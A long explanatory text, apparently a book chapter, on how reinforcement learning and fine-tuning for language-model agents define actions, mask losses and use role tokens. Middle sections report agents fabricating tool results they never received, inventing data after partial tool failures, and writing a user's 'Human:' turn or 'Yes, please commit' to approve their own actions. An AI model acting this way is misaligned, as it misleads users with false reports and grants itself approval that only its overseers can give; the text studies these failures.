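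*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO, 2025) applies the limit to each response as a whole, keeping or clipping all of it, because the reward is also for the whole response. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, 1.01 in the example, because their exact product would fluctuate wildly. According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), token ratios are steady but biased, the full product is unbiased but very noisy, and GSPO's average still has some bias. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping hardly mattered in their experiments, where it affected less than 5 percent of the loss, but their policies also changed slowly.

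### Agents that act over many turns

An agent's episode can contain thousands of tokens, and the only reward often comes after the last one. Most of the tokens don't affect anything outside the model. For this reason, *Let It Flow*, a 2025 paper on training an agent model called ROME, treats a whole chunk of interaction with the tools as one action. This lines up the steps of the decision process with the points at which the environment can react.

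Long token sequences also rule out discounting, a standard technique that gives less weight to rewards that are further away. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward ten turns away keeps 90 percent of its value, but a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps 0.004 percent and has almost no effect on training the early tokens. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the discount factor and λ have to stay at 1 when tokens are the actions. When turns were the actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a λ of 0.9 worked well.

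Li and colleagues identify another problem for token-level critics. Most steps add one token to the prefix, but a few add an entire web page, and a critic handling both tends to settle on an average. They therefore had the critic make one estimate per turn and gave all the tokens of a reply the same credit. Using versions of Qwen with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, they compared this with token-level PPO and with GRPO, a popular method that has no critic and gives every token in an episode the same credit. One of the test tasks was Sokoban, in which the model has to push boxes to marked squares.

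| Task and model | GRPO | PPO, token-level | PPO, turn-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Giving all tokens equal credit was enough for Ahmadian and colleagues' single responses, but here it often made training collapse. Most of the improvement comes from the critic, and switching from tokens to turns adds a clear gain in Sokoban and a very small one in WebShop.

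If each turn is an action, there are too many possible actions for any method to compare them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 64-token reply can take about 10²⁸⁸ forms. Zhou and colleagues therefore use both turns and tokens as actions. Their critic estimates the value of complete turns, and an ordinary token-level method trains the model within each turn, using the critic's estimate as the reward at the end. They prove that in the worst case a token-level critic's error is γ√L times as large as a turn-level critic's, where γ is the discount factor and L is the maximum length of a turn. For γ = 0.95 and L = 64, that is 7.6 times.

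One test was a game of Twenty Questions with 157 possible words, in which the model loses a point for each question until it guesses the word. Token-level PPO needed more than 100,000 games to raise its average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The difference in units explains only part of this, because ArCHer also reuses old games, which PPO discards. When trained on a fixed set of recorded games, the best version of ArCHer scored −14.1, modestly better than behavioral cloning at −16.8 and cloning only the best games at −15.4. Another version of ArCHer scored −20, the lowest possible result.

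### Chunks of five tokens

A developer can also choose a unit between a token and a response. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) groups consecutive tokens into "macro actions" of n tokens. With n = 1 this is ordinary token-level PPO, and as n grows it approaches the one-step problem, where the whole response is one action. The model still writes one token at a time, and only the credit and the clipping apply to macro actions.

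On summaries, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model matched the reward of ordinary PPO after 1,700 updates instead of 3,700, and human judges preferred its summaries in 74 percent of 50 comparisons. They preferred its dialogue only 52 percent of the time, which is no better than chance in a sample this size. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.48 percent of programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 6.98 percent for ordinary PPO.

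Treating chunks of text as actions seems to help mostly because it leaves fewer steps between an action and its reward, not because the chunks match the decisions a writer would make. Chai and colleagues tested phrases found by a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical structure of a sentence. Phrases earned higher rewards than single tokens, but chunks of a fixed length earned higher rewards still, even though they can start or stop in the middle of a phrase. The best length was ten tokens for dialogue and the whole response for summaries.

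Other researchers let the model find the units. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) trains agents to choose how many actions to bundle each time, on the grounds that no fixed length suits every situation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes systems that learn a small set of abstract actions, which a second model turns into tokens. Researchers have tested these systems only on models of moderate size.

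### Tokens and decisions

A tokenizer splits text into pieces that are convenient to store and process, without any information about what the writer was deciding. "Big Apple", an example from Chai and colleagues, is at least two tokens, but a writer who uses it to mean New York makes one choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that "2024" can take between one and four tokens, depending on the tokenizer. It adds that a model really decides only at the first token of a word, because that token largely determines the rest.

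The first few tokens of a long word such as "rhinoceros" usually determine the rest, but a year is different. If a tokenizer splits "2024" into four digits, the first two are easy to guess in a recent document, and most of the uncertainty is in the last. Suppose the model gives the whole year a probability of 0.1. The total log-loss is 2.30 whether the year is one token or four, but the average per token is 2.30 with one token and 0.58 with four. Splitting the text differently therefore doesn't change the cloning objective, but it changes any quantity that developers average, clip or discount by token.

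Writers also do not decide one word at a time. They may choose a whole argument before writing its first sentence, and they can change anything afterwards. The order of the words in the finished text may therefore differ from the order in which the writer chose them.

### A log of people writing

*ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded how ten graduate students in computer science wrote five research papers over four months. A browser extension logged 61,504 writing actions in their online editor, each with the time and the text before and after the edit. Two annotators labeled each action with the writer's apparent intention, chosen from a list of fifteen.

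| Intention | Share of the log | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Text production | 57.4% | Write new sentences |
| Clarity | 11.5% | Reword a phrase to make it simpler |
| Idea generation | 7.0% | Note the main point of a paragraph before writing it |
| Structural revision | 3.7% | Move part of a sentence somewhere else |
| Fluency | 1.4% | Correct grammar or a typing error |

In one logged action, a student changed "One important expct of studying a LLMs is" to "One important aspect of studying LLMs is". The published paper would contain only the second version.

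Across the five papers, the students added 118,960 words and deleted more than half as many, 62,679. The ratio of deletions to additions ranged from 30 percent in one paper to 68 percent in another. Some deletions are trivial, since correcting a word may count as deleting one and adding another. But the students also changed the structure late. When Le and colleagues compared the phases of each paper, structural revision sessions rose from 8 in the first third of the time to 29 in the last third, and clarity sessions rose from 43 to 99. In 57 percent of all working sessions, the writer switched between at least three intentions.

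The log can be described as a decision process, but its state, actions and horizon differ from those of the token-level one. The state is the whole document, including the text after the cursor, which is not part of a next-token model's input. An action can insert, delete or replace text anywhere. The horizon for these papers ranged from 5,059 to 27,239 logged actions, and several students contributed to the longest log.

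### What a finished text can teach

Next-token training works on finished texts even though nobody wrote them from beginning to end. Suppose that 60 percent of papers report good results and the rest report mixed ones, and that authors always choose the title last. They put the word "success" in 90 percent of titles for good results and 10 percent of titles for mixed ones. A clone trained on these papers has to write the title first. It uses "success" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and after such a title it reports good results with probability 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. "Success" and good results therefore appear together in 54 percent of its papers, the same share as in the originals.

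A model cloned from finished papers can produce similar papers, but it picks a title first and then results that fit it, whereas researchers usually have results before they settle on a title. The model imitates a hypothetical writer who produces polished text from the first word to the last and never revises. Finished text is enough to clone what people publish, but it contains little information about how they produced it.

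A polished article has had most of its errors removed, so it rarely shows how the writer repaired them. The equivalent in driving would be to cut every drift and correction from Pomerleau's recordings, which would remove the moments that show how to get back to the center of the road. A model can still learn something about repair from forum posts in which people correct themselves, or from the edit histories of software and encyclopedias.

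Le and colleagues tried to clone the writing process itself by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the log. They then had the model revise four abstracts 100 times each. It alternated between writing and revising much as people do, and used 9.75 of the fifteen intentions on average, compared with 6.75 for the original model. But all three human judges preferred the original model's text for fluency and coherence. The log came from only five papers, so we can't tell from this experiment what a much larger one would achieve.

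Predicting what a writer will do next is also hard. GPT-5 scored 0.41 out of 1 at naming the next intention from the current document, and BERT, a far smaller model, reached 0.64 after training on the log. The task is hard partly because several next steps may be reasonable, and partly because the log records only what happened in the editor. It leaves out whatever the students planned on paper, in other programs or in conversation.

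## Which words did the writer choose, and which came from elsewhere?

A finished text contains words its writer chose along with quotations, measurements and program output that the writer passed on. Unlike Pomerleau's recordings, a page doesn't separate the two.

### A forum post, span by span

Suppose somebody posts this question on a programming forum:

> My sales report is one row short. I ran `wc -l orders.csv` and got `4182 orders.csv`, but the report has 4181 rows. The manual says "The program skips the first line." Is that the reason?

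The command `wc -l` counts the lines in a file. Going through the post in order gives these labels:

| Span | Where the words came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| My sales report is one row short. I ran | The writer | Action |
| wc -l orders.csv | The writer, who could have counted the lines another way | Action |
| and got | The writer | Action |
| 4182 orders.csv | The computer | Observation |
| but the report has | The writer | Action |
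| 4181 | The reporting program | Observation |
| rows. The manual says | The writer | Action |
| The program skips the first line. | The author of the manual | Observation |
| Is that the reason? | The writer | Action |

Assigning the labels takes some judgment. The writer chose to paste the output but did not choose its digits. The labels also depend on whose choices we want to copy. The sentence about the first line is an observation here, but it was an action for the manual's author. Likewise, a user's message to a chatbot is an action for the user and an observation for the chatbot.

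### Policy terms and environment terms

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, write the record of an agent's work as a task x followed by a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on, where a is an action and o is the environment's response to it. In the forum post, everything up to "and got" is the first action, and the computer's answer is the first observation. The chain rule gives the probability of the whole record as a product:

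p(record | x) = π(a₁ | h₁) × P(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × P(o₂ | h₂, a₂) × …

Here h₁ is everything that came before the first action, h₂ is everything that came before the second, and so on. The π factors are policy terms, which describe what the agent does given the history, and the P factors are environment terms, which describe what the environment returns.

Behavioral cloning drops the environment terms, so a learner can copy a driver's steering without being able to predict the next camera image.

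The next-token prediction loss includes both the words a writer chose and the words that came from elsewhere. Suppose a model gives the command in the forum post a probability of 0.2 and the computer's answer a probability of 0.001. The command adds 1.61 to the log-loss and the answer adds 6.91. Behavioral cloning of the forum user would include only the 1.61, while next-token training includes all 8.52, about four fifths of which comes from words the user didn't choose.

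Counting every token as an action, as Rohatgi and colleagues do, gives the same total but credits the computer's answer to the demonstrator.

A language model uses the same weights to write commands and predict their outputs, so every program output in the corpus also changes how the model writes commands. If a separate network predicted the outputs, the loss on them would not affect the commands. A model can learn to use phrases such as "and got" as hints about where an action ends, but the log-loss counts the computer's digits the same way as the user's words.

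In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe such a model in general terms as a single probability distribution over an expert's actions and the environment's observations, which developers could fit to recorded demonstrations. They note that it predicts the expert and the environment well, but can go wrong once it chooses the actions itself, because it may treat its own choices as evidence about the world.

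Researchers call a model of how the environment responds a world model. Pretraining fits a policy and a world model together, in one network.

### What the environment terms teach

A model trained only on people's commands could learn that they type `wc -l` when a row is missing, without learning that the command prints a number. A model trained to predict every next token also has to learn what the command prints, because the output is in the text too.

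An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much of this knowledge is left out by cloning. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 records of another AI agent working in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. About 45 percent of the tokens in these records were terminal output. They trained one version of each model on only the agent's tokens, which is the usual practice, and another on both the agent's tokens and the output.

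They then measured how well the models predicted the terminal's responses in 300 new records. The version trained on actions alone was worse than the original model at most positions in the output. The version trained on both was better than the original, including on error messages. Part of that gain is trivial, since every output began with the same few words, but the improvement continued after them.

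Zhang and colleagues also measured the direction in which each kind of loss would move the weights. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity for actions and terminal output started at 0.83, so the two losses would at first have changed the weights in much the same way. It fell to the level of noise within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps. After that, a small update that improved the model's commands did almost nothing for its predictions of the output. The records came from a single AI agent and covered only terminal work, so the results might differ for other kinds of text.

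Developers also use the world model directly, by having one language model simulate the environment in which another practices. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter model to simulate all the tools an agent calls. Its prompt requires the simulator to check first whether the call is valid, return an error if it isn't, and invent realistic details, such as a file called "ProjectReport 2024 Q1.pdf" instead of "file1.txt".

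*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) begins its instructions with "You are the environment" and tells the model to return exactly what the real environment would, including failures. The simulator draws on the model's pretraining, but it can also look up rules and examples reconstructed from real records, and it keeps track of what has changed during the episode. If the real environment would reveal something the simulator can't determine, such as the contents of an existing file, the simulator has to produce something plausible and record that the answer is uncertain.

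The world model from pretraining is also a model of the world as people write about it. Suppose a command fails 2 percent of the time, and people post half of the failures on a forum but only 1 percent of the successes. About half of the outputs on the forum are then failures, so a perfect clone of the forum would predict failure about half the time. The command produced the outputs, but the forum's writers chose which ones to post.

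### Models that write the environment's turns

Since the model has learned both kinds of term, it can write an action and then write the response too. After "I ran `wc -l orders.csv` and got", a plausible continuation is a number and a file name, even if nobody has run the command. Developers therefore use a harness, software that stops the model after it writes a command, runs the command and adds the real output to the prefix.

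Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested thirteen models in a harness that didn't always stop them. The models answered questions with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. If a model wrote both a command and a final answer, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the command. Gurram counted a result as fabricated if the model reported it as coming from a tool but had received no tool output.

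| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% |

The nine commercial models made no tool call in 469 runs, and in 462 of those the model had written the command and the final answer together. The fabrication rates are lower bounds, because Gurram's automatic rule missed about a third of the cases that another language model flagged. The rates also depend heavily on the harness. One version of Qwen2.5 called a tool in 61 percent of runs in this setup and in 93.5 percent when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The models are also older than those in use today.

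Newer models sometimes write the user's part as well. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Edward James Young reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did this while monitoring training runs on its own. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" that asked for a change in how it monitored the runs, and then made the change. Young saw this with two versions of the underlying model, Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A commenter described another case, in which the agent asked whether to commit some changes to a project and then wrote "Yes, please commit" itself. When the user interrupted to say they hadn't typed it, the agent dropped the request.

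Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, collected similar cases, including one in which Claude asked itself whether to save its progress and took the question as the user's approval. Dwyer first suspected that the harness was labeling the model's internal messages as the user's. After publication, readers reported the same problem with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, often in conversations close to the maximum length. Neither post shows how often this happens or establishes the cause. A model could hardly write a convincing user message without having learned to predict such messages, but the harness may still be at fault for not blocking it.

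Agents also fabricate when the environment returns a faulty result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested this with tool results that were out of date, lacked the requested field or broke off before the requested value. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that the model that fabricated least overall, a DeepSeek model, still did so in 27.2 percent of the runs in which a tool returned only part of the data. Across 609 such runs with various agents, the agent retried the same call in only 55.

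In these tests, most fabrication came from agents that had retried a failed call once or not at all, rather than from agents that had failed repeatedly. The agents that fabricated had usually received plausible partial data and hadn't questioned it. Software that compares an agent's answer with the tool outputs can catch many fabrications, but it largely misses those built on partial data, because they are consistent with everything the tool returned.

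### Why a prediction of the world isn't an imitation

"Imitation" is a reasonable word for the writer's own choices. The forum user could also have counted the lines with `cat orders.csv | wc -l`, and a clone that types this instead is still a good imitation of a competent user. But the output came from the computer, which counted 4182 lines in that file. If a model writes `4190 orders.csv`, the line looks just as realistic but is false.

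In training, the model only has to forecast the computer's output. If the prefix leaves 1,000 line counts equally likely, the best forecast gives each a probability of 0.001, and no model can have an average log-loss below 6.91 on this span. When the model generates text, though, sampling picks one of the 1,000 numbers and writes it as if the computer had printed it. That number will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000, and nothing in the text shows how uncertain the forecast was.

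Some outputs don't involve this uncertainty. The command `echo $((17*23))` prints the product of the two numbers, and a good model can work out from the prefix that the answer is 391. It is then right because it did the arithmetic, whether or not the result resembles what computers usually print.

Gurram's results show how much scoring answers by their wording can overstate how often they are correct. He scored the same 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash in two ways. The first was a simple text comparison that accepted an answer if it shared certain words with a stored description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". The second recalculated what the tools should have returned and checked the model's calls and answer against it. The model scored 63.4 percent by the first method and 5.6 percent by the second, because it usually mentioned the right city or event but hardly ever ran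 a tool.

People can make the same mistake. Three annotators judged a sample of runs using the task descriptions. In 18 cases, most of them disagreed with Gurram's stricter check, and in eight of these the model had run no tool and had only described a plausible result.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text may require abilities that writing it didn't. One of his examples is a list whose entries each give the product of two primes, followed by the primes. To write the entry "3599, 59, 61", a person can pick 59 and 61 and multiply them. A model that predicts from left to right is given 3599 first and has to factor it. Similarly, researchers learn the results of an experiment by running it, while a model has to predict the results section from the sections before it.

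Yudkowsky concludes that next-token prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Commenters objected that a real network may not be able to learn everything the loss rewards, and that nobody expects one to factor very large numbers internally. One commenter also pointed out that human brains predict their own sensory input, and that performance on this task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the claim that training on human text can't produce abilities beyond those of the writers.

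He also rejects calling the network an "imitator" of human behavior, because predicting someone's mistakes is different from being prone to them. This distinction matters much more for what the network has to compute than for what it writes, since a perfect clone would still reproduce people's typos.

A user's reply to a chatbot reflects how the user writes, but it can also state a fact, such as whether the user approved a change to a project. A model can imitate the user's spelling and tone, but if it invents the reply "Yes, please commit", that reply is false even if the user would have typed exactly those words.

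## How do role markers and loss masks separate the agent from its surroundings?

A finished page doesn't separate actions from observations, but developers can add this split to the conversations they collect for fine-tuning, because software recorded who supplied each part. Role tokens, such as a marker that opens the user's turn, show the model who is speaking. A loss mask, a list of zeros and ones, selects the tokens that count towards the training loss.

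### From a conversation to a row of tokens

The model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, like any other text. A piece of code called the chat template joins the messages and puts role tokens around each one. Lambert lists three traditional roles: system (usually the developer's general instructions), user, and assistant (the model's replies). Agents also use a tool role for the output of programs. When the model is due to reply, the template ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant turn, so the model continues with a reply.

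Templates can also add text that nobody in the conversation wrote. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces several in its appendix, including one for Qwen2.5 that adds a statement that Alibaba Cloud created the model and one for Llama 3.1 that adds the model's knowledge cutoff date. Each model family also has its own role tokens, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, so a template from one family doesn't fit a model from another.

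Suppose a user asks an agent how many lines a file has. The agent runs a command, reads the result and answers. The table shows all the tokens in order.

| Part of the row | Who supplied it | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | Template | 0 |
| How many lines does orders.csv have? | User | 0 |
| Markers that close this turn and open the assistant's | Template | 0 |
| wc -l orders.csv | Model | 1 |
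| Marker that ends the assistant's turn | Model | 1 |
| Marker that opens the tool's turn | Template | 0 |
| 4182 orders.csv | Computer | 0 |
| Markers that close this turn and open the assistant's | Template | 0 |
| It has 4182 lines. | Model | 1 |
| Marker that ends the assistant's turn | Model | 1 |

The marker that ends the assistant's turn usually has a mask of 1 because the model has to learn when to stop. The harness waits for that marker before it runs the command.

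If m_t is the mask at position t, the loss is

L = − Σ m_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) / Σ m_t, summed over all positions t.

Pretraining corresponds to a mask of all ones. The mask above keeps only the agent's policy terms and drops the computer's output, which in the forum post added far more to the loss than the command did.

### Why masked tokens stay in the context

The mask changes the loss but not the model's input. Every prefix still contains the question, the markers and the computer's output, so the model can read "4182" before it writes its answer. If the developer deleted the output from the row instead, the model would have to produce the number without having seen it, and training would teach it to make up line counts.

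Masked tokens also affect what the model learns. The loss on "It has 4182 lines" depends on how the network processed the tool output a few tokens earlier, so the gradient passes back through that processing. The model therefore learns to use tool output, although nothing trains it to predict that output.

### Why developers mask tool output

In supervised fine-tuning, the usual reason for masking the computer's half of the record is that a deployed agent never has to write it, so teaching the agent to do so seems pointless.

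The case for masking is stronger in reinforcement learning. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to answer questions by querying databases. They warn that without a mask, training would reward the model for memorizing rows from particular databases, and tokens the model never chose would corrupt the policy's updates. They mask out everything the database tools return, both in the loss and in the ratios used to limit the size of each update.

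As a small example of the corruption, suppose a command prints "ok" half the time and "error" half the time, whatever the agent does. The agent succeeds if the output is "ok" and fails if it is "error". The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline is 0.5, so an episode with "ok" gets a credit of +0.5 and one with "error" gets −0.5. The model initially assigns each output its correct probability, 0.5.

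Without a mask, REINFORCE applies the credit to the output tokens too. After "ok", it raises the probability of "ok". After "error", it lowers the probability of "error", which also raises the probability of "ok". At first, each episode pushes the log-odds of "ok" up by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average push stays at 0.25 however far the prediction has moved. The model becomes nearly certain that the command will work, even though the command still fails half the time.

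The agent gains nothing from including the computer's output tokens in the loss, because the computer's behavior doesn't depend on the model's predictions. The gradient of the expected reward contains only policy terms, so adding terms for those tokens gives the gradient of something else.

Ordinary log-loss on the output doesn't have this fault. It gives every episode the same positive weight, whether or not the agent succeeded, so it would move the prediction towards the true 50 percent. The argument about credit therefore rules out rewarding the model for observations, but not training it to predict them. Memorization is still a concern with log-loss, more so for the rows of a particular database than for the behavior of a common command.

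### Giving the prompt some weight

Developers can also give prompt tokens a loss weight between 0 and 1, which in cloning terms trains the model to imitate its users a little as well as the assistant. Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a setting for this, with a default of 0.01, which OpenAI said could stabilize training when answers were short.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea in 60 training runs, combining ten prompt-loss weights, two 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three sets of training examples. They scored each run on 13 benchmarks. In two of the sets, the answers were several times as long as the prompts. They made the third set by reversing examples, so that the long text became the prompt and the model had to work out the instruction. Prompts in that set averaged about 179 tokens and answers about 15.

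The weight had a statistically significant effect only on the set with short answers, where the fitted curve peaked at a weight of 0.24. The prompts in that set were so long that even this weight gives the prompt about three times as much total influence on the loss as the answer. The best weight also depended on the task. On four benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, scores peaked at an intermediate weight, less than two percentage points above the worst setting. On the two that required long answers, a weight near 1 was best, beating the worst setting by around twenty points.

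Huerta-Enochian and Ko found little support for OpenAI's explanation, because small weights made the training loss less steady. Instead, small nonzero weights kept the model closer to its pretrained state, and they attribute the benefit to a combination of such restraining effects. They conclude that developers can safely ignore the setting when answers are long. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker, since their statistical model didn't fit the two long-answer datasets properly.

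A larger experiment seems at first to favor weights more generally. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) varied the weights on the prompt and the response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, leaving out the setting where both were zero. They trained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets at each of the 35 settings, for 525 training runs, and averaged each trained model's scores on five benchmarks. The best setting beat the conventional mask by 6.55 percent on average, and the conventional mask was never the best.

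The 6.55 percent gain is larger than a developer could expect. Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of the 35 settings separately for each combination of model and dataset, using the same five benchmark scores that they then reported. The conventional mask was one of the 35, so a gain calculated this way can never be negative. If all the settings were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 35 would still score about one point higher than a typical one, or 2 percent on a score of 50. Most of the 15 gains were below 3 percent. Six were between 10 and 20 percent, which is too large to explain this way unless scores vary widely between training runs. A fair estimate would need a separate set of benchmarks for choosing the weights.

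The conventional mask never won, but that is also weak evidence against it. If all 35 settings were equally good, any particular one would win none of the 15 comparisons about 65 percent of the time. Four of the other settings also put zero weight on the prompt, and differ from the conventional mask only by multiplying the whole loss by a constant.

The counts for individual benchmarks even give some support to masking the prompt. A nonzero prompt weight was best in 43 of 75 cases, which the paper treats as evidence against masking. But 30 of the 35 settings had a nonzero prompt weight, so chance would have produced about 64 such cases. Settings that masked the prompt were best in the other 32 cases, about three times as many as chance would predict.

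### Training on the terminal's replies

A user's question depends on the user, whereas a terminal's output depends largely on the command before it, so there is more reason to expect that predicting it would help an agent. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the 50,000 terminal records in which about 45 percent of the tokens are output. Their loss is

− [ Σ log p(action tokens) + λ Σ log p(output tokens) ] / ( A + λO ),

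where A and O are the numbers of action and output tokens. The usual mask corresponds to λ = 0, and the method they call ActObs uses λ = 1. The data and the amount of computation are the same either way, because the network processes the output in any case.

After fine-tuning, they trained every model with the same reinforcement learning method, GRPO, masking the output in the usual way. They then tested the models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 attempts at each, and on 225 code-editing tasks of a kind that appeared in neither stage of training. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does. All figures in the table are percentages.

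| Model and fine-tuning loss | Pass@1 after fine-tuning | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@16 after RL | Code editing, pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, actions only | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 5.6 ± 0.4 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 9.7 ± 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, actions and output | 4.4 ± 0.4 | 7.2 ± 0.4 | 19.1 ± 1.4 | 13.9 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, actions only | 9.2 ± 0.5 | 12.3 ± 0.5 | 23.6 ± 1.2 | 12.7 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, actions and output | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 11.0 ± 0.5 | 27.0 ± 1.3 | 14.2 ± 0.8 |

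Training the models to predict outputs as well as actions made little difference before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the 4B model trained on both did better at every number of attempts. The 8B model trained on both was somewhat less reliable on a single attempt but solved more tasks in 16 attempts, 24 compared with 21.

The margins are standard errors, which Zhang and colleagues estimated by resampling the attempts at each task. The clearest gain is in code editing at 4B, at between four and five standard errors of the difference. On Terminal-Bench, the 4B gain in pass@1 is nearly three. Both 8B differences there are just under two, so chance variation between attempts could explain them. The margins also leave out variation between training runs. A second run with the same settings but different random numbers could produce a different model, and the 8B gaps are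 small enough for this to matter.

### Why predicting output might help

Their explanation begins early in training, when the two losses start to move the weights in different directions. By the end of action-only training, the gradient of the output loss was about 41 times as large as that of the action loss, a sign that the model had fitted the commands but was far from fitting the output. With joint training, the ratio stayed near 0.5.

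The other part of the explanation is entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. After reinforcement learning, the jointly trained models had higher entropy. The difference was small at the start of a command and larger in the later tokens, which often hold file paths and options. A model that varies these details has more chances to find a version that works, which would explain why the 8B advantage appears only over several attempts. Wagenmaker and colleagues similarly argued that reinforcement learning can improve a cloned robot policy only through actions that the policy sometimes tries.

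But randomness alone can't explain the result. Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of the action-only 8B model until its entropy matched that of the jointly trained one, and it solved no additional tasks. Another policy in their comparison had even higher entropy but a lower pass@16. The higher entropy may therefore be a by-product of whatever helped, and the experiments don't isolate the cause.

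They also changed the output that the 8B model learned to predict. Pairing commands with output from other records lowered pass@1 after fine-tuning from 7.9 to 3.7 percent, while using unrelated computer logs in the same format left it at 7.9 percent. So learning wrong consequences for its commands harmed the model, but learning to predict plainly unrelated text did not. Their full 8B results don't include reinforcement learning from either version, so we can't tell whether the later gain needs true consequences or whether any extra text to predict would have kept the model from fitting the commands too closely.

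The benefit seems to depend on learning the output and the actions together. Another group of models trained on the output alone and then on the actions alone. After reinforcement learning, their pass@16 was 16.9 percent at 4B and 23.6 percent at 8B, no better than with action-only training.

### Predicting output during reinforcement learning

The model can also learn from the terminal while it practices. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, combine two losses:

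L = L_GRPO(action tokens) + λ × L_prediction(output tokens).

The reward affects only the first part. The second is ordinary log-loss, so it avoids the false optimism of the "ok" and "error" example.

Training a model to predict the terminal's replies is appealing because the replies show what its commands did, even when its attempts fail. During a Qwen3-8B model's training, often fewer than 15 percent of its attempts succeeded. If all the attempts at a task fail, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing when GRPO compares them.

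Training a model to predict the environment's responses to the model's actions resembles DAgger, with the computer in the demonstrator's place. Unlike the writers of a corpus, the computer responds to whatever the model does, including a foolish command, so its responses provide correct labels without extra work.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that values of the weight λ from 0.01 to 0.05 worked, and they used 0.05. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, training could collapse into attempts whose output was easy to predict but useless. The prediction loss takes the commands as given, so it doesn't directly reward commands with predictable output, but it does change the model weights that also produce commands. Shrivastava and colleagues also left the harness's format warnings out of the loss, because the model had memorized them within about 60 steps.

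On Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO roughly doubled the pass@1 of two models that had seen no expert demonstrations:

| Starting model | Before RL | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on expert demonstrations | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |

These are percentages of 445 attempts, five at each of 89 tasks. The 8B model's successes rose from 12 to 23, and the fine-tuned model's from 34 to 35. The fine-tuned model gained more on easier tasks similar to its training tasks, where its pass rate rose from 63.5 to 73.1 percent.

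The models trained with ECHO also got better at predicting the terminal's responses. The researchers measured each model's loss on the terminal's responses to commands from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. On one set of tasks, the average loss per token of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.24 to 0.07 with ECHO, while GRPO alone hardly changed it. Reinforcement learning with the usual mask evidently doesn't teach a model to predict its environment, even as the model gets better at acting in it.

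Zhang and colleagues reran ECHO on their own models after action-only fine-tuning. At 4B, ECHO's pass@1 was 5.9 percent, compared with 5.6 for GRPO. At 8B it was 9.6 percent, clearly worse than GRPO's 12.3, although ECHO's pass@16 was slightly higher. These results and the one extra success above suggest that predicting output during practice is most useful to a model that hasn't yet learned from demonstrations.

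A model that predicts terminal output well can also write convincing terminal output, so it relies more on the harness to stop it at the end of its own turn. None of these scores measure this possible drawback.

### Does a role token make a boundary?

The loss mask exists only during training, and the network never receives it as input. When the model is in use, only the role tokens separate the agent from its surroundings, and they are part of the prefix like any other tokens.

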